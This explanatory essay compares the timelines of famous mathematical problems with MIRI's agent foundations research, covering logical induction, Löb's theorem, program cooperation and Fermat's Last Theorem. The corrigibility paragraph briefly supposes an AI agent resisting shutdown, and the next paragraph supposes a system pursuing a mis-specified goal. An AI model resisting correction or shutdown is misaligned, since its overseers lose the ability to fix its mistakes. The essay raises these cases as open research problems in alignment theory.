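# How long foundational problems in mathematics and logic took, and what that says about agent foundations

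## The comparison and how to measure it

Agent foundations research seeks a mathematical theory of agents, including how they reason, decide and trust their successors, as groundwork for AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend). The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, made this research its main focus in 2013. About a decade later, the central questions still had no agreed answers. In June 2024, MIRI (2024) announced that its Agent Foundations team was leaving because two senior figures at MIRI, Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, had become pessimistic about significant results "within the relevant timeframes".

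MIRI's own verdict does not settle whether the program was failing or on the normal schedule for problems of this depth. The verdict concerned a deadline, since MIRI's leaders expected powerful AI to arrive before the theory would, and a program can move at an ordinary pace and still finish too late. Similarly, MIRI's chief executive wrote in *MIRI 2024 mission and strategy update* that the alignment field, MIRI included, had made little progress relative to what the task requires. Neither statement compares progress with how quickly people have solved similar problems before.

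*Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) sets out MIRI's agenda, which is largely a list of questions. How should an agent learn about a world that contains the agent itself? If an agent runs a fixed program, what does it mean to ask what would have happened if it had acted differently? How can an agent trust a successor smarter than itself, whose actions it cannot predict? How can an agent assign a probability to a mathematical statement it has not had time to prove?

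The last of these is what Soares and Fallenstein call logical uncertainty, where a reasoner can't work out what follows from what it knows. For example, nobody has computed the digit of pi in decimal position 10^40. Asked whether it is a 7, a sensible person would say the chance is about one in ten. Standard probability theory requires the probability to be 0 or 1, because the digit follows from the definition of pi and the theory assumes a reasoner who already knows everything that follows from what it knows. Soares and Fallenstein give the example of a box holding a complicated machine that drops a ball into one of two chutes. A reasoner might know exactly which machine is in the box and still be unable to work out where the ball will land. They want rules for logical uncertainty that are as good as the ordinary rules of probability are for dice.

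This question has at least a candidate answer. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) describes logical induction, a method that prices mathematical statements like shares while a slower process produces proofs. The prices must be good enough that no trader with limited computing time and limited risk can make unlimited profit from them. The field has made less progress elsewhere, and Levine still treats precise definitions of an agent's goals and beliefs as something to work toward.

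### Reference classes

A reference class is a set of past cases similar enough to a new one that a forecaster can use their outcomes to predict it. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman gives the standard example in *Beware the ‘inside view’*. In the 1970s he led a team writing a school textbook on judgment and decision making. After about a year he asked everyone to estimate privately when they would finish a draft, and most guessed around two more years. He then asked the team's curriculum expert, Seymour Fox, how long similar teams had taken from the same stage. Fox, who had also guessed about two years, recalled that roughly 40 percent had never finished and that the rest had needed seven to ten years. The book took eight more years, and the ministry that had wanted it never used it.

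Kahneman called the accuracy of that forecast a fluke. He claims only that the method gives a baseline from the record of similar projects, if the forecaster has chosen the class properly. The forecaster then adjusts that baseline for whatever is special about the current project.

An invented example shows how much the estimate depends on the condition. A group has worked on a deep problem for ten years without an answer. Before the work began, an observer would have given it a 50 percent chance of eventual success. Assume that efforts doomed to fail never have an answer at year ten. If the observer compares the group with twenty famous conjectures that mathematicians eventually proved, eighteen of which were still open after ten years, the chance of success falls only slightly, to 0.9 / (0.9 + 1), or 47 percent. If the observer instead uses twenty new theories that eventually worked out,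 only four of which still lacked an answer at year ten, the chance falls to 0.2 / (0.2 + 1), or 17 percent.

An observer can't choose a reference class from the numbers alone. *Multitudinous outside views* points out that the choice already requires some idea of which events are similar, which is often what is in dispute. Kahneman's advice is to pick several classes, look at the statistics of each, and think harder if they disagree. He thought the Oxford planning researcher Bent Flyvbjerg would advise the same (Conversable Economist, *Reference class forecasting: an origin story from Daniel Kahneman*, 2023). For agent foundations they do disagree, and much of the disagreement comes from mixing two kinds of mathematical work.

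### Formalization and proof

Formalization turns a vague question into exact definitions and statements, and proof settles a statement that is already exact. A problem is well-posed if it is exact enough that everyone would agree whether a proposed answer settles it. It usually makes sense to ask on what date somebody solved such a problem.

The 23 problems David Hilbert posed in 1900 are a useful test because some were stated exactly and others were not. The Simons Foundation's *Solved, Unsolved and Unsolvable* (2026) marks only seven as resolved without qualification after 126 years. The third problem was whether any solid with flat faces can be cut up and reassembled into any other of equal volume. Max Dehn found a counterexample within the year. The tenth was to find a general procedure for deciding whether a polynomial equation has whole-number solutions, and Yuri Matiyasevich proved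 in 1970 that none exists.

Hilbert's looser problems are harder to classify as solved or unsolved. Mathematicians now consider the fourth too vague to have a clear resolution. The sixth called for axioms for physics. People supplied them for classical mechanics in 1903 and for fluid dynamics in 2025, and the foundation expects the work will probably never end. The fifteenth called for a method of counting geometric figures to be made rigorous. Haibao Duan and Xuezhi Zhao offered a way to do this in 2020, but specialists have not agreed on whether it fully solves the problem.

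The Clay Mathematics Institute announced the seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000, with a million dollars attached to each. Experts wrote an official description of every problem, and as Scientific American's *Hilbert Walked so the Clay Mathematics Institute Could Run* observes, the status of each is well defined. By contrast, Hilbert's 23rd problem was too vague for a prize, since it was simply "further development of the methods of the calculus of variations". The same article credits Hilbert's vaguer problems with pushing mathematicians to work out what the right questions were, which the prize problems may or may not do.

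Even when a problem is stated exactly, the date recorded for its solution can be wrong. Josip Plemelj published an apparent solution to Hilbert's 21st problem in 1908, and Andrei Bolibrukh found a counterexample in 1990. But everyone understood the question, and one counterexample corrected the error.

It is harder to tell when a definition is finished, because a definition is not true or false in the way a theorem is. People judge it by whether it captures what they meant and by what they can prove with it, and they may change their minds about both. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff gave an exact account of learning from experience, in which an ideal learner considers every computable explanation of its observations and favors the simple ones. According to MIRI's *From Philosophy to Math to Engineering*, some very sophisticated thinkers concluded that this solved the problem of inductive inference.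 It did not fully solve it, partly because, as Soares and Fallenstein explain, Solomonoff's learner sits outside the world it is learning about and receives one bit of information at a time, whereas a real machine is part of its world. Solomonoff had answered an exact version of the question, but fifty years later MIRI's researchers were still looking for the version they needed. The MIRI essay concludes that people are fairly good at turning mathematics into engineering and much worse at turning philosophy into mathematics without leaving something out.

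The two kinds of work overlap. *Justifying Definitions in Mathematics* (2013) discusses what the philosopher Imre Lakatos called proof-generated definitions, which mathematicians adopt, often after trial and revision, because they need them to prove a particular conjecture they value. One of Lakatos's examples is Constantin Carathéodory's definition of a measurable set (roughly, a set to which one can consistently give a size), which owes its form to a theorem about extending measures. If a definition makes possible a theorem that people badly wanted, its arrival can be dated approximately, which weakens the contrast a little. Proofs also depend on definitions. *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof* (2026) argues that proofs built on the wrong definitions are unlikely to teach anyone much.

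Most of the central questions of agent foundations call for formalization. One problem on the 2014 agenda begins "What, formally, is the induction problem" facing an agent inside its own environment. On logical uncertainty, Soares and Fallenstein wrote that it was not yet clear which properties a good set of starting probabilities should or could have. Altair's *Agent foundations* (2025) describes researchers who are "still working out what mathematical objects are the right ones".

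One exception is an open problem in Levine's survey about Löb's theorem, a result in logic that lets two programs prove they will cooperate. The problem is to determine how long the shortest proof of the theorem's conclusion can be when the proof of its hypothesis has a given number of symbols. Someone could settle this for a given proof system next week, and everyone would know it was settled. The larger questions do not have this form, so the time it took to prove a famous conjecture is at best indirect evidence about them.

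### Three measures of time

Even for an exact problem, "how long did it take?" has several honest answers. Three measures cover most of what people mean:

- **Time since posed** is the number of years from the first clear statement of a question to its answer.
- **Time since the tools existed** is the number of years from the last major idea the solution needed to the solution itself.
- **Final effort** is the number of years the solvers themselves spent on the step that settled the question.

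In a hypothetical case, somebody states a conjecture in 1800, and generations of mathematicians try to prove it and give up. In 1990 a researcher in another field publishes a theorem that turns out to supply the last missing idea. A mathematician sees the connection in 1997, starts work, and finishes the proof in 2000. The time since the problem was posed is 200 years, the time since the tools existed is 10 years, and the final effort is 3 years.

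A defender of a research program that has run for ten years without an answer could accurately cite the 200-year figure to argue that ten years is very little time, and a critic could just as accurately cite the 3-year figure to argue that it is too long.

The time since a problem was posed includes decades in which nobody was working on it or could have solved it, and it depends on what counts as the first clear statement. For logical uncertainty, the choice of starting date makes a large difference. Counting from MIRI's turn to agent foundations in 2013, the question was 13 years old in 2026. But Soares and Fallenstein trace the study of probabilities for logical sentences back at least to work by Jerzy Łoś in 1955, which would make it at least 71. The starting date is even less clear when the task is formalization, because stating the question clearly is a large part of the work.

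Time since the tools existed comes closer to measuring how long a problem goes unsolved once it is solvable, but people can calculate it only after the problem is solved. For an unsolved problem, nobody knows whether the last necessary idea appeared twenty years ago or has yet to appear. Even for a solved one, historians can argue about which idea was the last major one. Final effort is the easiest measure to picture and also to misuse. It leaves out everyone who tried and failed, and the years the solvers spent learning the field. It also counts calendar years, so three years of work by one person counts the same as three years by fifty people.

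For agent foundations, we can measure only the time since its problems were posed. If we compare its first decade with the final effort that solved a problem in mathematics or logic, we are comparing a whole search, including false starts, with only the last part of a successful one.

### The five cases

The comparison includes Fermat's Last Theorem because it is the best-known example of a precisely stated conjecture that took a long time to prove. It says that no two cubes of positive whole numbers add up to another cube, and that the same is true for every higher power. It stayed open for more than three centuries, and the three measures give very different figures for it.

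The foundations of probability required a search for axioms. People calculated odds for games and insurance long before mathematicians agreed on a short list of rules from which the calculations follow. Probability is also the case closest in subject to logical uncertainty, where researchers are trying to extend those rules to reasoners who cannot see every consequence of what they know.

Progress on computability depended on defining what it means for a mechanical procedure to solve a problem. Altair uses it as a model for agent foundations, arguing that once people had a definition of computation that captured what they wanted to build, they could make progress on important questions without going back to check against reality. This makes it the most favorable to agent foundations of the five comparisons, which is a reason not to rely on it alone.

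P versus NP is the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. The question is exact and still open. Without it, every case on the list would be a success, and the list could show how long success took but not how often such efforts fail. Fox could give Kahneman the 40 percent figure because he remembered the teams that had given up. None of the five cases here is a research program that its members abandoned, and including P versus NP only partly makes up for that, since people may yet solve it.

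The case solved with AI is the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that on November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic announced a proof he had found with the company's model Claude. He released it as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Two Lean organizations endorsed it the next day, according to *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026).

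If AI can do this for a 167-year-old conjecture, the older timings may be a poor guide to the next decade. Several former MIRI theorists have joined an organization called Resolution, partly to find out whether AI can speed up their research. Gillen writes in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* that it is unclear how much AI will help. That doubt is reasonable because, although a computer can check a proof of an exact statement line by line, there is no such check for whether a definition of "goal" or "belief" is the right one.

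## Agent foundations research, 2013 to 2026

The 2014 agenda is a good starting point because Soares and Fallenstein wrote down what they hoped to solve before anyone knew how it would go. They chose six topics, looking for problems that few others were studying and on which people could make progress immediately. Each problem also had to matter for making AI safe, not just more capable, and had to be one that people could not safely hand over to machines.

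One problem is logical uncertainty, such as uncertainty about a digit of pi that no one has computed. Another is decision theory, where the problem is to define the best action for an agent that is a fixed program and will take only one of the actions it considers. Suppose such a program plays a game against an exact copy of itself. If it holds the copy's move fixed while comparing its own options, it is reasoning about situations that can't occur, since the two always move alike. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a theory of logical counterfactuals, which would explain what would follow if a program gave an output that it does not give. The theory would also have to cover a copy written in another programming language, and one that makes the same move only 98 percent of the time.

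Vingean reflection, named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, is the problem of trusting a successor smarter than oneself. An agent can't do this by predicting everything the successor will do, because if it could, the successor would not be smarter. The topic of realistic world-models covers agents that are part of the world they are learning about. It includes the problem of recognizing the same thing under a new theory. For example, a machine told to make diamond, defined as an arrangement of atoms, must still be able to find diamond in its model after it learns quantum physics.

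The remaining topics are corrigibility and value specification. A corrigible agent lets its operators fix their mistakes by correcting it or shutting it down. It is hard to design goals under which an agent will neither resist being shut down nor try to get someone to shut it down. Value specification is the problem of getting a machine to pursue what people actually want. A system trained on many examples of happy people, all labeled "good", might build mechanical dolls that look happy.

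Few of these problems had an exact version in 2014. The trust problem did, and there a theorem from 1955 stood in the way.

### Löb's theorem and trust in a successor

Peano Arithmetic (PA) is a standard list of axioms for the whole numbers. It is strong enough that logicians can code statements about proofs as statements about numbers, so PA can express the sentence "PA proves S". Martin Löb's theorem is that PA can prove a sentence S whenever it can prove the conditional "if PA proves S, then S".

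The conditional looks like a harmless statement of confidence in PA, and one might expect PA to be able to prove it for every S. By Löb's theorem, PA can prove it only for sentences that it can prove anyway. Take S to be "0 = 1". If PA could prove "if PA proves that 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", it would also prove that 0 = 1 and would be inconsistent. (This case is one of Gödel's incompleteness theorems.)

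Suppose a machine takes an action only after proving in PA that the action is safe, and it is considering whether to build a smarter successor that follows the same rule. By reading the successor's design, the machine can prove that the successor will take an action only if PA proves the action safe. To approve the design, the machine must also prove that if PA proves the action safe, then the action is safe. By Löb's theorem, it can prove this only for actions that it can already prove safe by itself. It would have to go through the successor's possible actions one by one, which defeats the purpose of building a smarter machine.

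Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this the Löbian obstacle in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013). They had refined the work at MIRI workshops in November 2012 and April 2013. They used "tiling" for an agent that approves successors much like itself, which then approve similar successors, like a repeating pattern of tiles.

A parent machine can get around the obstacle by using stronger axioms than its successor, including the assumption that whatever the successor proves is true. But each successor must then have weaker axioms than its parent, so the machine can prove less each time it replaces itself.

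Soares and Fallenstein agreed that practical agents would have to reason with probabilities, but they defended studying agents that make decisions by formal proof. They argued that people already use formal logic when they need extremely high reliability, as with autopilot software, and that many of the obstacles facing such agents had also appeared in early attempts to combine logic with probability.

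### Programs that cooperate by proof

Löb's theorem also has a constructive use in the prisoner's dilemma, where two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so both defect and get 1.

In the 1980s Howard and McAfee separately considered games between computer programs that can read each other's source code. Each described a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself. No opponent can exploit such a program, but it will defect against any program whose source code is written differently, even if the two work identically.

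*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studied a more flexible program, FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove in PA that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. As long as PA proves only true things, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. It is less obvious what two FairBots will do when they play each other, since each searches for a proof about the other, and mutual defection seems as consistent as mutual cooperation.

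The two FairBots cooperate. Let S be the sentence "both FairBots cooperate". If PA proves S, then each FairBot finds a proof that the other cooperates, so S is true. This reasoning can be formalized in PA, so PA proves "if PA proves S, then S". By Löb's theorem, PA proves S, so both FairBots find their proofs and cooperate.

Vladimir Slepnev had already shown this in an unpublished draft. Barasz and colleagues added PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. FairBot cooperates with a program that always cooperates, although it could safely defect and get the payoff of 3. PrudentBot defects against that program but still cooperates with FairBot and itself. Barasz and colleagues also looked for a useful sense in which one program of this kind could be the best, but found several obstacles.

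FairBot in its original form may have to search forever for a proof. Andrew Critch's *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) contains a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. If two FairBots look only at proofs up to length k, they defect when k is too small to complete any proof and cooperate when k is large enough. Levine's list of open problems includes finding an explicit value of k that is large enough in a specific proof system.

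The tools for this result had existed for decades by 2014. Löb's theorem was almost sixty years old, and economists had been studying programs that read each other for about thirty years. The proof takes only a few lines once FairBot is defined, so the missing piece was mostly the definition.

### Logical induction

In *Logical Induction* (2016), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues offered a partial solution to the problem of logical uncertainty. They noted that a major obstacle was that nobody knew what would count as a satisfactory answer. They therefore had to propose a test of good reasoning and show that some method of reasoning passes it.

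The test works like a stock market. Every mathematical sentence has a share worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. Each day the reasoner posts prices, and a price of 75 cents means it gives the sentence a 75 percent probability. A slow process also adds proven theorems to a list. On day n, for example, the list might hold everything PA can prove in at most n characters.

A trader is a procedure that produces buy and sell orders each day based on the prices so far. Its running time on day n must grow no faster than some fixed power of n. It can make money without interpreting the sentences. For example, if a sentence and its negation sell for 40 cents each, a trader can buy both for 80 cents, and the pair is certain to be worth $1.

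The size of a trader's orders must also vary continuously with the prices. Suppose a sentence is equivalent to the claim that its own price today is below 50 cents. If traders could switch abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents, they would all buy just below 50 cents and all sell at 50, so no price would be stable. With continuous orders, there is always some price in between at which they do neither.

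By day n, the theorem list has ruled out some ways of labeling the sentences true or false. Each remaining labeling puts a value on everything the trader has bought and sold so far. The trader exploits the market if these values, across all days and each day's remaining labelings, have a lower bound but no upper bound. A logical inductor is a market that no efficient trader can exploit.

For instance, suppose the market priced "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, and a trader bought one share a day. If the theorem reached the list on day 10, the trader could never have been down more than $4.50. Every share would be worth $1 from then on, so the trader would be $500 ahead by day 1,000, and the profit would keep growing without limit.

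Garrabrant and colleagues proved that logical inductors exist by giving an algorithm for one. Each day, the algorithm gives each of a growing number of traders a budget and combines them into one large trader. It then searches for prices at which the large trader can gain almost nothing.

#### A far digit of pi

Some lists of positions in pi grow so fast that the reasoner can write down each position long before it can compute the digit there. For one such list, the question on day n is whether the digit at the nth listed position is a 7. Suppose the market always prices "yes" at 30 cents.

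A trader sells one share for 30 cents. It waits until the theorem list settles that digit, pays out $1 if the digit is a 7, and then sells a share in the latest question. If one digit in ten is a 7, then after 1,000 sales the trader has collected $300 and paid out about $100. An early run of 7s would cause only a limited loss, while the trader's gains would grow without limit. So a logical inductor can't keep the price at 30 cents. It can't keep it at 4 cents either, because then a trader could profit by buying.

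Garrabrant and colleagues proved that the prices on such a sequence approach 10 cents if no efficient method, even one that uses the market's own prices, can pick out positions where 7s are more or less common than usual. The price for each digit later moves to $0 or $1 as the theorem list reaches that digit.

The result describes the long run and does not give the price on day 1,000 or the day by which prices will have settled near 10 cents. Garrabrant and colleagues showed that no program can calculate, for every provable sentence, a day by which its price is sure to be close to $1. Such a program could be used to decide whether any given sentence has a proof, which is known to be impossible.

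#### What it settled

Garrabrant and colleagues collected 17 properties from the earlier literature that people had wanted in a reasoner of this kind. They designed their algorithm to have only two of them: being computable and hard to exploit in practice. Ten more followed from that design, including long-run consistency, sensible statistical guesses like the one about pi, and a form of trust in one's own future beliefs. This is good evidence for a definition, since people had asked for those ten separately and for different reasons.

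One of the other five properties is that belief in a general rule should approach certainty as the reasoner sees more and more instances of it. No method can combine this with two of the properties the algorithm already has. The algorithm also fails on efficiency. Garrabrant and colleagues called their account "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical", and compared its role to that of Solomonoff's ideal learner, which nobody can run but which has inspired practical methods. The algorithm also doesn't select which problems to work on, so a user can't direct it to a particular conjecture.

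The problem of logical counterfactuals also remained open. In 1993, a mathematician could say something sensible about what would follow if Fermat's Last Theorem were false. Once the theorem was proved, assuming it false led to a contradiction, and in standard logic anything follows from a contradiction. The probability a logical inductor assigns to the theorem being false goes to zero, and Garrabrant and colleagues had no guarantee that the inductor's beliefs about what would follow from it are reasonable. Decision theory needed to handle a case with the same difficulty, in which an agent choosing between actions asks what would happen if its program gave an output that the program does not give.

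#### When the question was posed

Scott Aaronson, a complexity theorist outside MIRI, wrote in *Stuff That's Happened* that readers of his blog had repeatedly raised the paper's question. The question is also much older than MIRI, and I. J. Good recognized it in 1950. In 1964 Haim Gaifman defined what it means for probabilities on logical sentences to be consistent, and Garrabrant and colleagues use his definition.

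Ian Hacking came closer to Garrabrant and colleagues' solution in 1967. The classical argument for the rules of probability is that anyone who breaks them will accept a set of bets that is sure to lose money. Hacking wanted a weaker test that a reasoner with limited deductive ability could pass. Garrabrant and colleagues found his methods unsatisfactory but called their own approach "quite similar to his in spirit".

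The time since the problem was posed was 49 years counting from Hacking, 52 counting from Gaifman, and two counting from the 2014 agenda. Some of the ideas were recent. Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock had built a learning algorithm from a prediction market in 2012, and Aaronson had argued in 2013 that understanding logical uncertainty required computational complexity theory. If either was the last major idea needed, the tools had existed for three or four years. Because the answer covered only part of the problem, these times apply only to that part.

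### Later frameworks

The work that followed produced new definitions more often than it closed problems on the 2014 list.

Functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Soares published in 2017, is a rule for agents that others can copy or predict. The agent treats its choice as the output of a mathematical function and picks the output that would lead to the best results if every instance of the function returned it. It cooperates with an exact copy of itself in the prisoner's dilemma. The rule depends on logical counterfactuals, and Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledged having no general theory of these.

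Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency*, which first appeared in 2018, reorganized the agenda around the single difficulty that an agent is part of the world it acts on and made of the same stuff. It maps open problems and includes no major new theorem.

Garrabrant introduced Cartesian frames in 2020. A frame is a table with a row for each choice open to the agent, a column for each thing the environment might do, and the resulting state of the world in each cell. The same world can have many tables, so researchers can compare different ways of dividing it into an agent and an environment.

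His finite factored sets followed in 2021. They describe a set of possible worlds as combinations of independent factors, and researchers can use them to infer from statistical data which events come before others. The main theorem shows that a purely structural notion of independence corresponds to the ordinary probabilistic one. The framework is an alternative to Judea Pearl's causal diagrams, which require someone to choose the variables in advance.

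Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began publishing work on infra-Bayesianism in 2020. Standard theories of learning usually assume that one of the learner's hypotheses is exactly right, which can't be true of an agent smaller than the world it lives in. Kosoy and Appel let a hypothesis describe only part of the world by making it a set of probability distributions. The agent chooses the policy that does best in the worst case within the set. They proved results about learning and decision-making in this setting, including for some games in which another party predicts the agent's choice.

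### MIRI's change of course

Very few people did this work, though the figures here count different things. Six people wrote the 2014 paper on program cooperation, and five, all at MIRI, wrote *Logical Induction* two years later. According to *miri 2024 mission and strategy update*, MIRI kept its Agent Foundations team at the same size in 2021 and 2022 and did not try to expand it. A commenter on that post guessed that perhaps 10 to 20 people had ever tried an original approach to alignment.

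Agent foundations was MIRI's main focus for only part of the period. From 2017 to 2020 it worked mainly on a separate, engineering-heavy research program. In December 2020 Soares wrote that this program had "largely failed", and MIRI then cut back its alignment research and looked for other plans.

In January 2024 MIRI's chief executive announced that policy and public communication would probably take priority over research. MIRI thought it very unlikely that the alignment field would make progress quickly enough to prevent human extinction. In fall 2023 it had polled most of its researchers on when AI with general human-level abilities would arrive. The median answer was nine years, about as long as had passed since MIRI took up agent foundations. At the end of 2024, MIRI (2024) repeated that its own research and the wider field's had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster".

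MIRI's Agent Foundations team closed in mid-2024. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Demski (posting as abramdemski, 2024) wrote that he would continue much the same research. He thought the secrecy of some of MIRI's work had cut researchers off from feedback and slowed them down significantly. If he is right, the slow pace reflects both how MIRI organized its research and how hard the questions were.

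Lisa Thiergart of MIRI disagreed with the new priorities. In a dissent added to the January announcement, she argued that research was MIRI's greater strength in the medium to long term and that MIRI should keep a substantial focus on it. She wanted MIRI to do more experimental work and to use its experience in agent foundations to support regulation.

The commenter who guessed at 10 to 20 people objected to the pessimism itself, arguing that so few people had tried, many of them with similar assumptions, that their failure was weak evidence that the problem was out of reach. The commenter added that conceptual progress can be invisible from outside until it suddenly arrives, as it did with Newton, Darwin and Einstein. The point about numbers is strong, but the historical examples are weaker because they are all successes, and a stalled program that is about to succeed looks much like one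 that never will.

There is some evidence that the ideas have spread beyond MIRI. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025), a paper on how several AI systems can learn to work together, includes the FairBot argument in an appendix. Levine reports that Duclaux and colleagues have produced machine-checked proofs of the cooperation results in Lean, with an automated system that writes the proofs for pairs of programs. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer instead study programs that run each other's code rather than search for proofs. Each program has a small chance of acting without running the other's code, which stops the simulations from going on forever. Supporters consider this approach more robust than proof search. This work shows that people have found the ideas useful for theory, but it is much weaker evidence that the ideas will make AI systems safe.

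### The work in 2025 and 2026

Since MIRI's team closed, the work has spread across small groups such as Resolution, independent researchers, universities and AI companies.

Demski returned to the Löbian obstacle in *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025), twelve years after Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's draft. Stuart Armstrong had noted in 2013 that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities, but he had not shown that such agents would preserve themselves through their successors. *Understanding Trust* sketches basic results of this kind for agents that maximize expected utility, the average value of the outcomes weighted by their probabilities. The paper covers several versions of updateless decision theory, Wei Dai's proposal that an agent should follow the policy it would have chosen before making any observations.

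Other researchers have been trying to work out what an agent believes. Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt of Google DeepMind proved that, under certain assumptions, one can recover an agent's model of cause and effect from its choices alone. In an example adapted from Levine, treatment A can cure only patients who have a hidden condition, and treatment B can cure only patients who don't. An experimenter varies how common the condition is, tells the agent the rate, and watches which treatment it picks.

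Suppose the agent switches from B to A when 25 percent of patients have the condition. At that point it must regard the two as equally good, so 0.25 times A's cure rate equals 0.75 times B's. The agent is therefore acting as if A's cure rate, among the patients it can help, is three times B's. Richens and Everitt repeat this kind of test across many changes to the environment until they recover the whole causal model that matters for the agent's goal. The recovered model is exact if the agent always makes the best choice, and approximately right if it makes small mistakes.

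In a follow-up with David Abel, they extended the approach to agents that pursue goals in several steps. For goals of n sequential steps, the error in each recovered probability shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. So the longer the sequences an agent can handle, the more accurately an observer can reconstruct its model of the world.

The 2014 agenda called for a way to find human concepts inside a machine's model, which these theorems only partly provide. The first requires the experimenter to know the agent's goal already. Without further assumptions, behavior alone can't reveal both what an agent wants and what it believes, because many combinations of the two lead to the same choices. The theorem also doesn't show how the agent stores its model, or whether it stores one.

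John Wentworth and David Lorell work on a related question, whether two minds that predict the world equally well must divide it into the same concepts. Their theory of natural latents gives conditions under which the hidden variables in one model must translate into those of the other, even if the conditions hold only approximately. Levine describes natural latents as "a first answer". Sam Eisenstat approaches the same question through his theory of condensation, which concerns how concepts form from the information an agent uses to make predictions.

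By 2026 the field also had a peer-reviewed journal open for submissions, Alignment Journal, which pays its reviewers and has Kosoy on its senior editorial board. One paper under review there extends the follow-up theorem to agents that act partly at random and can't see everything around them.

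## Fermat's Last Theorem

Around 1637 the French mathematician Pierre de Fermat wrote his theorem in the margin of a book. In modern notation, the claim is that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. He added that he had a marvelous proof, which the margin was too narrow to contain. Nobody has found that proof. His son published the note in 1670, after Fermat's death.

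### Partial results, 1637 to 1955

Mathematicians began with single exponents. A solution for exponent 6 would also give one for exponent 3, since a⁶ is the cube of a², and the same reasoning applies to any multiple of a smaller exponent. Every exponent above 2 is a multiple of 4 or of an odd prime, so it is enough to rule out those, as the mathematician Kevin Buzzard explains in *On the ingredients for Fermat*. Fermat dealt with exponent 4 and Leonhard Euler dealt with exponent 3 in the eighteenth century, which left the primes from 5 upward.

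In the early nineteenth century Sophie Germain proved a result that covered many exponents at once. If p and 2p + 1 are both odd primes, as with 5 and 11, then any solution with exponent p must include a number divisible by p. This restricted the possible solutions but did not rule them all out for any exponent.

Ernst Kummer went further in 1847. He used certain complex numbers to break aᵖ + bᵖ into simple factors. In these larger number systems, a number may factor into primes in more than one way, but Kummer showed that the proof still works for some primes, which he called regular. This proved the theorem for all regular prime exponents, including every odd prime below 37. His ideas became part of the groundwork for algebraic number theory, but they did not prove the theorem for all exponents.

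A prize of 100,000 gold marks offered in 1908 drew 621 incorrect proofs within a year, according to Anthropic's account of the theorem. By 1993 mathematicians had proved the theorem for every exponent up to four million, according to Rubin and Silverberg's *A Report on Wiles' Cambridge Lectures*, but infinitely many exponents remained.

### The link to elliptic curves

The eventual proof came through a different subject, the study of elliptic curves. An elliptic curve has an equation that sets y² equal to a cubic in x with no repeated roots, such as y² = x(x + 9)(x − 16). The curve is modular if, for almost every prime p, the coefficients of a single modular form, a kind of highly symmetric function, give the number of solutions to the equation when numbers are replaced by their remainders after division by p.

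The curve above is an example. When numbers are replaced by their remainders on division by 11, 15 pairs (x, y) satisfy the equation. Mathematicians add one "point at infinity", making 16, and subtract this total from 11 + 1 to get −4. The coefficient of t¹¹ is also −4 when t is multiplied by (1 − tⁿ)(1 − t³ⁿ)(1 − t⁵ⁿ)(1 − t¹⁵ⁿ) for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. The two calculations agree for every prime from 7 upward, because this product is a modular form and the curve is modular.

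In 1955 Yutaka Taniyama posed problems that amounted to a weak version of the conjecture that every elliptic curve with rational coefficients is modular. Goro Shimura gave the conjecture its present form around 1962 to 1964. It became widely known only when André Weil published it in 1967 as an exercise for the reader, according to Wiles's *Modular elliptic curves and Fermat’s Last Theorem* (1995), which contains the proof.

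None of this had anything to do with Fermat at first. From the late 1960s Yves Hellegouarch connected Fermat's equation with curves of the form y² = x(x + aⁿ)(x − bⁿ), but he used known results about the equation to study the curves. The example above is the curve of this form that comes from 3² + 4² = 5². In 1985 Gerhard Frey proposed using the curves to study the equation, though the Abel Prize (2016) citation dates his idea to 1984. He argued that a solution with a higher exponent would produce a curve too strange to be modular.

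Jean-Pierre Serre turned Frey's suggestion into a precise conjecture, and Kenneth Ribet proved it in the summer of 1986. Every modular form has a whole number called its level. For a modular elliptic curve, the level depends on the primes at which the curve becomes singular, and for Frey's curve these are the primes dividing a, b or c. Ribet showed that if the curve were modular, one could remove all the odd primes from the level, leaving a form of level 2 that still matched the curve up to multiples of p. But no suitable form of level 2 exists, so Frey's curve can't be modular.

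If Fermat's equation has a solution with a prime exponent of at least 5, then Frey's curve exists, and by Ribet's theorem it is not modular. Frey's curve belongs to a class called semistable elliptic curves, so a proof that all curves in this class are modular would create a contradiction and rule out the solution.

### How Wiles worked

When Ribet finished, most experts thought the modularity conjecture was "completely inaccessible", in the words of the Abel Prize citation. Andrew Wiles, then at Princeton, started working on it as soon as he heard about Ribet's result. He had tried to prove Fermat's theorem as a child and put it aside as a graduate student because the old methods seemed exhausted. Since then he had specialized in elliptic curves and modular curves, which the problem now required. In a note for the Shaw Prize, he recalled that he soon found it inadvisable to discuss the work,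 and he kept it private for most of the next seven years.

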